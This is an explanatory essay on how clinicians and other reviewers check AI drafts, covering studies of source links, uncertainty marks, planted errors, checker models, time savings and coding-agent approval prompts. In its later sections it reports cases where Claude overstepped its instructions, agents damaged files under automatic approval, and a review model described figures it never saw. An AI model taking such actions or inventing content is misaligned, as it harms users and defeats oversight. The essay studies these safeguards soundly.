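If clinicians miss two thirds of the errors in AI drafts, a clinic can give them more time or a better interface. Software designers have mostly worked on the interface, adding links to sources, shading doubtful words, and making reviewers answer questions before they can continue. These features help patients only if they change what reviewers do. Many experiments measure trust or satisfaction as well as behaviour, and reviewers' attitudes often don't match their behaviour. Most participants have been online workers, office staff or scientists, so there is some uncertainty about how well the results apply to clinicians.

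### Having to supply the right answer

Some review forms let a person reject an AI suggestion with one click. Others also require a correction, which seems stricter because the reviewer has to work out the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this requirement on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the sentence was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion.

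Participants subject to the requirement rejected fewer suggestions; they accepted more wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the preprint, they judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the others, and this small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review* mentions the additional missed errors but not the reduction in false alarms, which makes the requirement look worse than it was.

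Even when two interfaces lead to equally accurate review, the type of error matters to a clinic. A wrong dose that goes out can injure someone, while a false alarm may take up two minutes of a colleague's time. Rejecting a draft in a health record usually means writing the reply oneself, which is more work than approving it. A button that sends a doubtful draft to a colleague, without requiring a correction, would make rejection as easy as approval. Based on Beck and colleagues' results, the button would probably expose more errors but also send the colleague more correct drafts.

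The experiment also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they were among the most accurate tenth. This had no clear effect, perhaps because the bonus was small or because participants were already trying. Their attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical later accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and although they raised more false alarms, they were more accurate overall. A clinic might therefore want a sceptic among its reviewers, but the study can't show that making an enthusiast more sceptical would have the same effect.

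The type of error made a much larger difference than the form. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors that they could see only by applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. Outdated vaccination advice poses the same problem in clinics.

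### Links from the draft to its source

Provenance is information that links a statement in a draft to its source. It should make checks quicker. A clinician who reads "your potassium was normal" can click on the sentence and see the laboratory result, or see that there isn't one.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface of the same name on 26 researchers at NASA. The interface splits both the AI's answers and the source papers into single claims, matches them, and shows which claims in an answer lack support and which claims in the papers the answer omits. Each participant edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that open the quoted passage.

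The participants' average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Their behaviour barely changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

so a text that nobody touches scores 1. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. The researchers trusted the text less but kept about as much of it. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, and they had only about 20 minutes per task in which to learn the interface and do the editing.

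This result is less damning than it sounds, because a participant could have corrected every false number without noticeably changing the score. The drafts contained only the model's own mistakes, with no planted errors to count. The study does show that a clinic can't assume its staff are rewriting a tool's output just because they distrust the tool.

The evidence for plain sources is better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined explanations and sources in chatbot answers. According to a summary by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones.

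A source helps a reviewer check an answer only if it supports that answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three models which sentences in a document had led to their answers, then tested whether those sentences alone would produce the same answers. On average, the sentences did so in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers therefore search for a passage that passes this test, which they call verifiable provenance. The passage is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. They developed the method partly for journalists who want to extract officers' names from police files that can run to dozens of pages. A journalist could check a name against a few sentences instead of the whole file.

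When an interface shows only the minimal passage a model needs to reproduce its answer, the answer may still be wrong, because the model can misread a sentence the same way twice. The passage also leaves out whatever the model ignored. Suppose page 3 of a chart lists a blood thinner and page 30 records that a cardiologist stopped it. If the model overlooks page 30 and writes that the patient takes the drug, it can reproduce that answer from page 3 alone, so the clinician sees only page 3. She gets convincing support for a false statement and has less reason to open the rest of the chart.

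Simple text matching has a related weakness. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts values from research papers and shows how closely each one matches the text. This should expose an invented number, but a real number from the wrong row would match perfectly. Beck and colleagues' participants missed about a quarter of such errors. Scientists used the tool in four projects. Between the first and last trial rounds, the share of values they edited fell in three projects and rose from 12% to 25% in the other. The AI's instructions changed between rounds, so these figures don't show whether the match signal helped.

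### Marks for uncertain words

Reviewers rarely have time to open every source, so designers have tried to show them where errors are most likely. A language model assigns a probability, *p*, to each piece of text it writes. Software can shade each word according to 1 − *p* so that unlikely words stand out. If the model builds a word from several pieces, the software can use the geometric mean of their probabilities. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean is about 0.71, which gives the word an uncertainty of 0.29.

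The number measures how predictable the word was, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. The interface might therefore not shade an invented "normal" after "your potassium was".

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw answers with no marks. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shaded words. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

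People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for those without marks. Agreement rose by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, as intended. For others, the many unshaded words may have made the answer look more reliable than it was, but this is a guess. Scores for each reasoning step didn't raise agreement, but participants who saw them did less checking of their own. They clicked a link in an estimated 32% of cases, compared with 56% for those without marks. A separate breakdown in the paper gives lower figures, so the direction of this change is more certain than its size. One participant explained that the tool already summarised the key information.

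None of the marks made the final answers significantly more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% right. The participants were laypeople who couldn't answer the questions from memory. A clinician would benefit more from a warning about a particular drug, but she might also skip the chart because the marks make the answer seem already checked, as participants apparently skipped the links.

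Better marks would give reviewers something they can judge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and the paper proposes that software find and highlight such contradictions. A contradiction is easier to act on than a probability because reviewers can see both conflicting statements in the text. The system in *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly groups and ranks doubtful passages and shows the reader why each is in doubt and what to do about it. In a test, 18 people who could check only part of a text verified it more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence marks and found the work less demanding. Everyone in that comparison had some marks, so it provides little evidence about whether marks are better than none.

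### Deciding before the draft appears

A form can make the reviewer state her own view before a draft can influence it. In the clinic, the screen could first show only the patient's message, and the clinician would choose whether the patient should come in today, come in this week, or stay at home with advice. The draft would then appear, and the software could flag any conflict between it and the clinician's choice.

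A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on. Medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists, long before language models existed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI suggestions compared with ordinary explanations. The most effective designs were often those participants found frustrating or cumbersome. If the step is a multiple-choice question, someone in a busy clinic who resents it can pick the first option every time.

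Ghosh and colleagues tested 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group answered questions about what the plan took for granted, a second answered questions about how the result would change if a step were different, and a third answered both sets. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two sets seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, however, so choosing a design by user survey would have favored the less effective one.

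These participants judged the AI's plan, which is not quite the same as answering before seeing the AI's answer. But the question about assumptions also works well for patient messages. In the simulated reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, all the advice could have been reasonable for a stomach bug. Asking what the reply assumes leads the reviewer directly to its diagnosis.

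*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers some support for having users form their own judgment first. The researchers inserted misinformation into a chatbot's answers and recorded how people worked. Those who adopted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the answer. Those who adopted more kept going back to the chatbot's text. Careful people may both work this way and adopt less misinformation, so the study doesn't establish that requiring users to form their own judgment first would reduce how much they adopt.

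A clinician's first judgment can also be wrong, so the form should record her initial answer but let her change her mind after reading the draft. The question makes most sense for messages that mention serious symptoms, because clinicians asked it about every appointment request would soon answer without thinking.

### Disclaimers and "early draft" labels

Labels are the easiest feature to add, and they have some effect in experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which warnings about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. They also cite evidence that the phrase "I'm not sure, but…" makes people rely less on wrong answers and works better than an impersonal remark about uncertainty. Yet they begin by observing that people still accept wrong answers even though chatbots everywhere carry warnings. The effect found in experiments may not last in daily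 use, where a clinician reviewing forty drafts a day would see the same warning forty times, rather than a few times in one sitting.

The software company Atlassian tested a label on 903 office workers, who reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It contained no plan for getting employees to use the new service, and it measured success by website visits rather than by the number of requests. Some participants saw rough notes and others saw a version that AI had polished. Those who saw the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure, although they spent 62% more time on it.

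A third group saw the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Atlassian reports that this almost entirely removed the effect of the polish. The share of reviewers who considered the proposal highly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and their willingness to criticise it returned to the level for the rough notes. Atlassian doesn't report what share of the flaws this group found, which is the figure a clinic would need. Because the label and the request appeared together, either could have caused the change. Managers and people over 45 found the flaws about as often with the polish as without it, which is mildly encouraging for experienced clinicians.

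The finding about polish is probably more useful than the one about the label. A drafting tool could show the clinician short notes to approve, such as "repeat stool test after four weeks", and write the courteous version after she has settled the content. She would also need to approve the final text.

### Placeholders and planted errors

When a draft needs a fact that the software doesn't have, the software can insert a placeholder instead of guessing. The draft might read "Your potassium was [result]", and release control would block it from being sent until someone filled the gap. Draft One, the police-report tool, works roughly like this. The block matters because physicians in the dictation study sometimes signed notes that still had marked gaps.

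Requiring the clinician to fill the gap doesn't ensure that she fills it correctly. Beck and colleagues found that people avoid typing a correction when they can, and a hurried clinician could type "normal". A stricter placeholder would accept only a value that she selects from the chart, with its date. Both kinds of placeholder work only for facts that the designers anticipated or the software recognises as missing. If the model writes "normal" without looking for a result, the note will have no placeholder for that result.

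From time to time, the clinic plants a known mistake in a draft and records whether the reviewer corrects it. The clinic uses these results to estimate how often its reviewers catch errors during ordinary work, which it can't learn from its logs. The software must mark the altered draft so that release control never sends it, whatever the clinician clicks, and must show her the original afterwards.

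Such a test needs patience. If the true detection rate *d* is about one third and the clinic wants to know it to within ten percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, it needs roughly

1.96² × *d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 85 planted errors

With 300 drafts a day and one planted error per 100, measuring the clinic as a whole takes about 28 working days. Measuring each of ten clinicians separately would take more than a year, so the method is better suited to evaluating a clinic than to reviewing an individual's performance.

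The result also depends on which errors the clinic plants. Beck and colleagues' participants would have done very well on a test of digit errors and poorly on one that required applying the rules. Police departments can plant obvious errors in Draft One reports to check whether an officer read the text at all, but these reveal little about whether the officer would catch subtle mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more careful design for testing AI systems that review scientific papers. Each paper has one clean copy and three altered ones, with errors that vary in kind and severity. The clean copy is used to measure false alarms, which planted errors alone would not reveal. A clinic could likewise count how often its reviewers damage drafts that an independent clinician has found correct.

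Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but there is little evidence for this. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and this did not meaningfully affect how well people judged the next seven. But four of those seven were wrong, so errors were common for everyone. Clinicians who learn that they have just missed a planted overdose might react more strongly.

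### A second model as checker

A second language model can check every draft before the clinician opens it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built such a checker at Stanford. The basic version received the patient's message, the draft and some information from the health record. An enhanced version also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts, using a list of 59 error types, from clinical omissions to a lack of empathy.

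The basic checker found 29% of the errors that the physician had labelled, and 23% of its flags matched one of the physician's. With the past replies, these figures rose to 58% and 44%. More than half of the better version's flags were therefore false alarms by the physician's standard, though some may have been real errors that the physician overlooked, since the comparison rests on one person's labels. The checker also flagged twice as many drafts as the physician did for communication and readability problems, and fewer for clinical reasoning problems.

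Even a checker of this quality could help. Suppose that it finds 58% of errors, that the clinician acts on every correct flag, and that she still catches a third of the rest. Together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.58) × (1 − 1/3) = 72%

If she stopped looking for unflagged errors, she and the checker would still catch 58%, well above the third that physicians caught alone in the simulation. But she has to recognise which flags are correct, and with so many false ones she may start to dismiss them all. The calculation also assumes that the checker and the clinician miss different errors, and the total is lower if they tend to miss the same ones. A clinic that let unflagged drafts skip human review would depend on the checker alone and send 42% of the errors to patients.

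Researchers have tested automated checkers on a larger scale by planting errors in scientific papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and had two openly available models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the text. They never detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the results show that it rises. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway, so a checker can also fabricate content. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to keep a log of evidence while reading a paper. It found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative tested.

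Stronger models catch many more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because each missed some that others caught. A clinic could also run several checkers, but their false alarms would add up too, and Litvak didn't measure those.

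Papers may be easier to check than messages to patients. A paper often reports the same result in the abstract, the text and a table, so a model can spot a change in one by comparing it with the others. A short reply to a patient seldom repeats information, so the checker has to compare it with the patient's chart. Clinicians could assess flags quickly if each flag quoted its evidence, but the quotations would need checking too. In Fang and colleagues' audit, the log supported 98.3% of the model's review points, but about one log entry in eight misrepresented the paper.

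### Matching features to errors

Source links, uncertainty marks, early judgments, placeholders and second checkers can each direct a clinician to a particular problem. The table matches them to four kinds of error and omits features that only affect how carefully people read or measure how well they read. The entries are partly inferred from how each feature works, since few experiments report detection by type of error.

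| Feature | False statement that the chart contradicts | False statement that requires medical knowledge to spot | Missing fact that is in the chart | Missing fact that nobody recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | Yes, if the clinician opens the right passage | Rarely | Only if the tool also lists unused facts | No |
| Uncertainty marks | If the model was unsure of the words | If the model was unsure of the words | No | No |
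| Judgment before the draft | Sometimes | Yes, if she knows the answer | If she thinks of it | If she thinks to ask |
| Placeholders | They can prevent some guesses | No | For expected facts | For expected facts |
| Second model | Often, if it can read the chart | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only by suggesting a question |

Omissions are hard to catch with any of these features, and better engineering can only partly change that. An omission is a fact the patient needs that is missing from the draft. Source links and uncertainty marks attach to words in the draft, so they can't point to a missing fact. Software can compare the draft with the sources it can read and list every fact the draft leaves out, but for a short reply that is nearly the whole chart. PaperTrail lists unused claims in this way, and someone still has to decide which of them matter.

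That decision is difficult even for physicians. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one invented item and six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Five of six physicians removed the invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and only the least experienced left it in. Of 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand, 21 left out the same item as the AI. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical, which may well be true, but physicians can also overlook the same things. A checker that learns from past replies, like the one at Stanford, could then treat a common omission as good practice.

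A second model that chooses relevant facts from *S* can find some omissions, and stronger models will presumably find more. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Even a model that chose perfectly from *S* would miss the facts in *N* that no source contains. Suppose the parent of the child with ketoacidosis had described the vomiting but hadn't thought to mention the child's constant thirst. The chart, the message and the draft would be consistent, and the clinician would learn about the thirst only by asking.

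## The time review takes and what it adds

Reviewers need time to follow a source link, open the chart or ask a parent about a child's thirst, and hospitals introduced drafting tools because their clinicians were short of time. A clinic needs to know whether drafts still save time after proper checking and how much review improves the replies, since reviewers could spend that time on patients instead.

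### When a draft saves time

A draft saves time if reading it, editing it and sometimes discarding it takes less time than writing the reply unaided. Let *w* be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, *r* the time to read a draft, *e* the average editing time per draft, and *s* the share of drafts that the clinician discards. The condition is

*r* + *e* + *s* × *w* < *w*

The third term is there because a clinician who discards a draft still has to write the reply.

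Suppose, for illustration, that writing a reply takes 3 minutes and reading a draft takes 0.75. Half of the drafts need a minute of editing, so *e* is 0.5, and the clinician discards 30%. The expected total is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.15 minutes, which saves 51 seconds per reply. The table varies the share of drafts the clinician keeps and holds the editing time per kept draft constant.

| Drafts kept | Reading | Editing | Starting again | Total (minutes) |
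|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.50 | 2.61 |
| 33% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.14 | 2.40 | 3.29 |

The clinician breaks even when she keeps about a third of the drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians used 12% to 20%. At 20%, she would lose about 18 seconds per reply if she read every draft in full. She can avoid the loss by rejecting bad drafts after a sentence or two, since she breaks even if she spends an average of 27 seconds reading each draft. Rejecting a draft quickly is safe because she then writes her own reply, but she still needs to read in full any draft she intends to send.

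Checking a draft probably needs more than 0.75 minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read 180 words, slightly more than the average draft in the oncology simulation, but not to compare anything with the chart. If a clinician keeps 70% of the drafts, she can spend at most 73 extra seconds checking each of those before the whole saving is gone. Only checks beyond those she would make when writing unaided count toward that limit. A clinic that counts the full 51 seconds as a gain assumes that checking a draft takes no longer than reading it.

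Reviewing drafts that nobody needs also takes time. Suppose only 20 of 100 messages need a reply, and the others are thank-you notes or messages a colleague has already handled. Drafting replies to the 20 that need one saves 17 minutes. If the software drafts replies to all 100, the saving disappears once the clinician spends about 13 seconds on each of the 80 unneeded drafts. She could request a draft only when she wants one, but then she would have to wait for it. At UC San Diego Health, drafts took an average of 55 seconds to arrive on one day in January 2024, although current models may well be faster.

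### What the logs from patient messages show

The study by Tai-Seale and colleagues is the closest to a controlled trial of how AI drafts affect the time physicians spend on replies. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer primary care physicians in San Diego to get drafts immediately or after three weeks. Another 70 physicians from the same departments worked without drafts throughout. Across 10,679 replies, drafts were associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and 17.9% longer replies. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that could be due to chance. For a physician who had spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing, the medians in one group before the trial, these changes mean about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

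Physicians also had little time to save, because they typically needed just over a minute to write a reply, and reading a draft takes up part of that. The two complete drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce are 103 and 160 words long and take 26 to 40 seconds to read, yet median reading time in that group rose by only five seconds. Many physicians presumably skimmed the drafts. Others may have read them after clicking "start with draft", when their time was already being logged as writing.

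*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 days with AI drafts and 35 days without them at Stanford. The 162 clinicians in the study used 20% of the available drafts on average. The time from opening a message to sending the reply rose by 12 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Pharmacists in primary care used the largest share of their drafts (44%), and their time per reply rose by 54 seconds, but the study included only eight of them.

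The clinicians nonetheless reported less work exhaustion, and their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Their belief that the tool saved time was about as strong after the pilot as before. Only 73 of the 162 completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group, so part of the improvement may come from who chose to answer. But a similar pattern appeared in another live pilot, summarised by Hu and colleagues, in which 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load and 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings but a widespread sense of relief.

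Relief is a real benefit in a profession with so much burnout. But physicians may feel it because editing a decent draft is less tiring than writing one, or because they are accepting drafts without checking them. Most of the physicians in the simulation with four faulty drafts also felt relieved, and they missed most of the errors.

The largest log study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), followed 75 health professionals in New York City for ten months. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they used a draft and 355 when they started from scratch.

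Those figures allow a rough test of the calculation above. If 20 of 100 messages get a reply and staff use the draft for 19.4% of those replies, they use about four drafts and save 24 seconds on each, or 93 seconds in total. Spending one second on each of the 96 unused drafts would cancel that saving. The 24-second figure may also be too high, since staff presumably used drafts for the messages that were easiest to answer. The researchers suggest that future systems write drafts only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

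A 2026 Dartmouth study covers far more material, 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, but it measures editing instead of time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that drafts are often too long, leave out follow-up questions and include irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, so physicians may spend longer editing than they would writing. The team has yet to study how long the editing takes, so the evidence doesn't yet support the headline. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. He also says that colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but the San Diego logs don't support this.

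All of the timed studies used models from 2023 or 2024. Better drafts would raise the share that clinicians keep, and the table suggests that this matters more than faster editing. The Dartmouth team reduced editing by 26% by adapting models to how individual physicians write. No log study has yet shown that such gains save time with a newer model.

### Three times the code, half again as many reviewers

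Patients send roughly the same number of messages whether or not a clinic uses AI, but in software development, AI also increases the amount of work that needs review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month.

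The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with at least one human-written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

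Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no human looked at rose about ninefold, which is more than the change in their share suggests. The number with a substantive review also rose, by about two thirds, even though their share fell, so the company's reviewers were doing more work than before. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. Approvals without comment are what one would expect from reviewers who had run out of time, though they don't prove carelessness.

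Quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be partly because the lost human review had been catching very little, and partly because the automated reviewers replaced it adequately. But reversals and quick fixes mostly reveal faults that somebody notices soon. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that the company may have labelled mainly its safer changes as AI-written. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so few other companies would have seen output grow this fast.

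Code reviewers seem to respond to volume in the same way. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams are moving towards AI review because the number of pull requests is growing. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. A reviewer who relies on an AI explanation of AI-written code may repeat the model's misunderstanding, as may a clinician who checks a draft only against an AI summary of the chart.

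### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents give people even more to approve. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it originally asked for permission each time. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

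Such a high rate is as ambiguous here as it was for the clerk who confirmed nearly every referral grade, so Anthropic tested whether people would reject a planted dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

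Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier at the core of its auto mode, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it had let through, so adding human review after the classifier would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and they probably make the classifier look better than it is. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own customer database is at stake may read more carefully. The planted commands were also obvious, which made them easier to catch for a classifier built to block destructive actions. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Low stakes are a less convincing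 explanation for the fall in rejections during a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

Independent evidence supports this, although the samples are small or selective. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains.

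A long run of approvals can also mislead the designers of an agent that uses past decisions to predict what a user will permit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A clinic would make the same mistake if it stopped reviewing refill requests because staff had approved the last 500 unchanged.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often because they involve preferences as well as safety, but users may also review them more carefully because a plan comes once and describes the work in ordinary language. This is a reason for a clinic to ask the clinician one clear question about the medical advice instead of making her confirm the greeting, the recipient and each paragraph separately.

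Designers can also eliminate some approval requests by having an agent work in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where it can't affect anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. The method depends on setting the sandbox's boundary correctly. It also has no equivalent for the last step in the clinic, because a wrong dose, unlike a bad file, can't be discarded once a patient has read it.

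### Does the reviewer improve the text?

The planted command tested whether people stop something dangerous. Most of a reviewer's work is editing ordinary text, and these edits can make a good draft worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, such as writing a crisis memo or evaluating a supplier's contract. Participants with AI used one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by 8%. Expert graders scored the results out of 7, and people without AI averaged 3.5. For some tasks, the graders also scored answers the models produced without human involvement. These scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and the best were above 6.

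People's work with AI scored near 4.3, whichever model they used. They improved a weak model's poor drafts, but with a strong model they submitted work that scored well below what the model produced alone. If clinicians behave the same way, a hospital that buys a better model without changing its review will get faster replies of the same quality.

This result warrants caution, partly because the flat line rests on averages for 13 models, based on different numbers of participants, and one unusually good or bad average near either end could tilt it. The estimated slope was close to zero and not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.85), but the experiment may have been too noisy to detect a modest improvement. The scores also measure overall quality, so a reviewer who deletes one dangerous sentence but makes the rest clumsier might protect a patient and still lower the score.

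Recruitment is another concern, because the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. But they had at least a year of professional experience and had passed a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants, so they were unlikely to be careless amateurs. They could also double their $15 fee by scoring 5 or more, which gave them good reason to submit a strong model's answer unchanged. Many didn't, which suggests that they couldn't tell it was better than their own version, or that they hadn't got such a good answer from the model. However, the cases were invented, whereas a clinician often knows things about a real patient that the model was never given.

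A reviewing physician may also add a question that the draft lacks. In the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that she might have to adjust her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues summarise, 13 retina specialists compared several kinds of answers to common patient questions. Answers that an expert had written with GPT-4's help scored highest for quality, ahead of those from experts alone and AI alone. The models in that comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is consistent with Merali's finding that people improve the work of weaker models. Whether specialists still improve the best current drafts is an open question that matters to any hospital about to buy a drafting tool.

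*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a better AI improves the joint result if people judge its ability correctly. If they underrate it, the joint result still improves, but much more slowly. If they overrate it, a better AI can make the joint result worse.

A small example shows how the last case could happen. Suppose an upgrade reduces the share of wrong drafts from 5% to 4%, but reviewers overestimate the improvement and now catch a quarter of the errors instead of half. By the formula for residual errors, the share of wrong messages that reach patients rises from 2.5% to 3%.

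Merali's flat line doesn't match any of these cases exactly. It could come from a mixture of people who overrated the models and people who underrated them, but the experiment wasn't designed to find the cause. The theory suggests that bringing people's view of the AI closer to its real ability would help. A clinic could show each clinician the errors she missed and the correct passages she made worse. Telling staff to be more vigilant might only move them from overrating the tool to underrating it.

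### Reviewing everything, a sample or the risky drafts

A clinic that can't review every draft well, such as the earlier one with 300 drafts a day and only 400 minutes for review, has to decide how its clinicians should spend their review time.

If the clinic reviews every draft, each one gets 80 seconds. A clinician sees every message before it goes out, so every draft stays advisory and the clinician has at least a chance of noticing something unexpected. But each review is less thorough. Checking the draft against the chart is probably the first step reviewers skip, and they spend most of their time on drafts with nothing wrong. The testers' results suggest that reviewers will also catch less as the day goes on.

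In sampling, reviewers check some drafts thoroughly and leave the rest unchecked. Oregon's documentation standard permits this for repetitive work. Suppose the clinic checks 30 of its 300 drafts each day, and 5% of all drafts are wrong. The sample has about an 80% chance of containing at least one wrong draft. If reviewers catch a third of the errors they see, they have about a 40% chance of noticing one in a day and 92% over five days. Sampling therefore reveals a common fault within a week or so, and the clinic can then correct the software's instructions.

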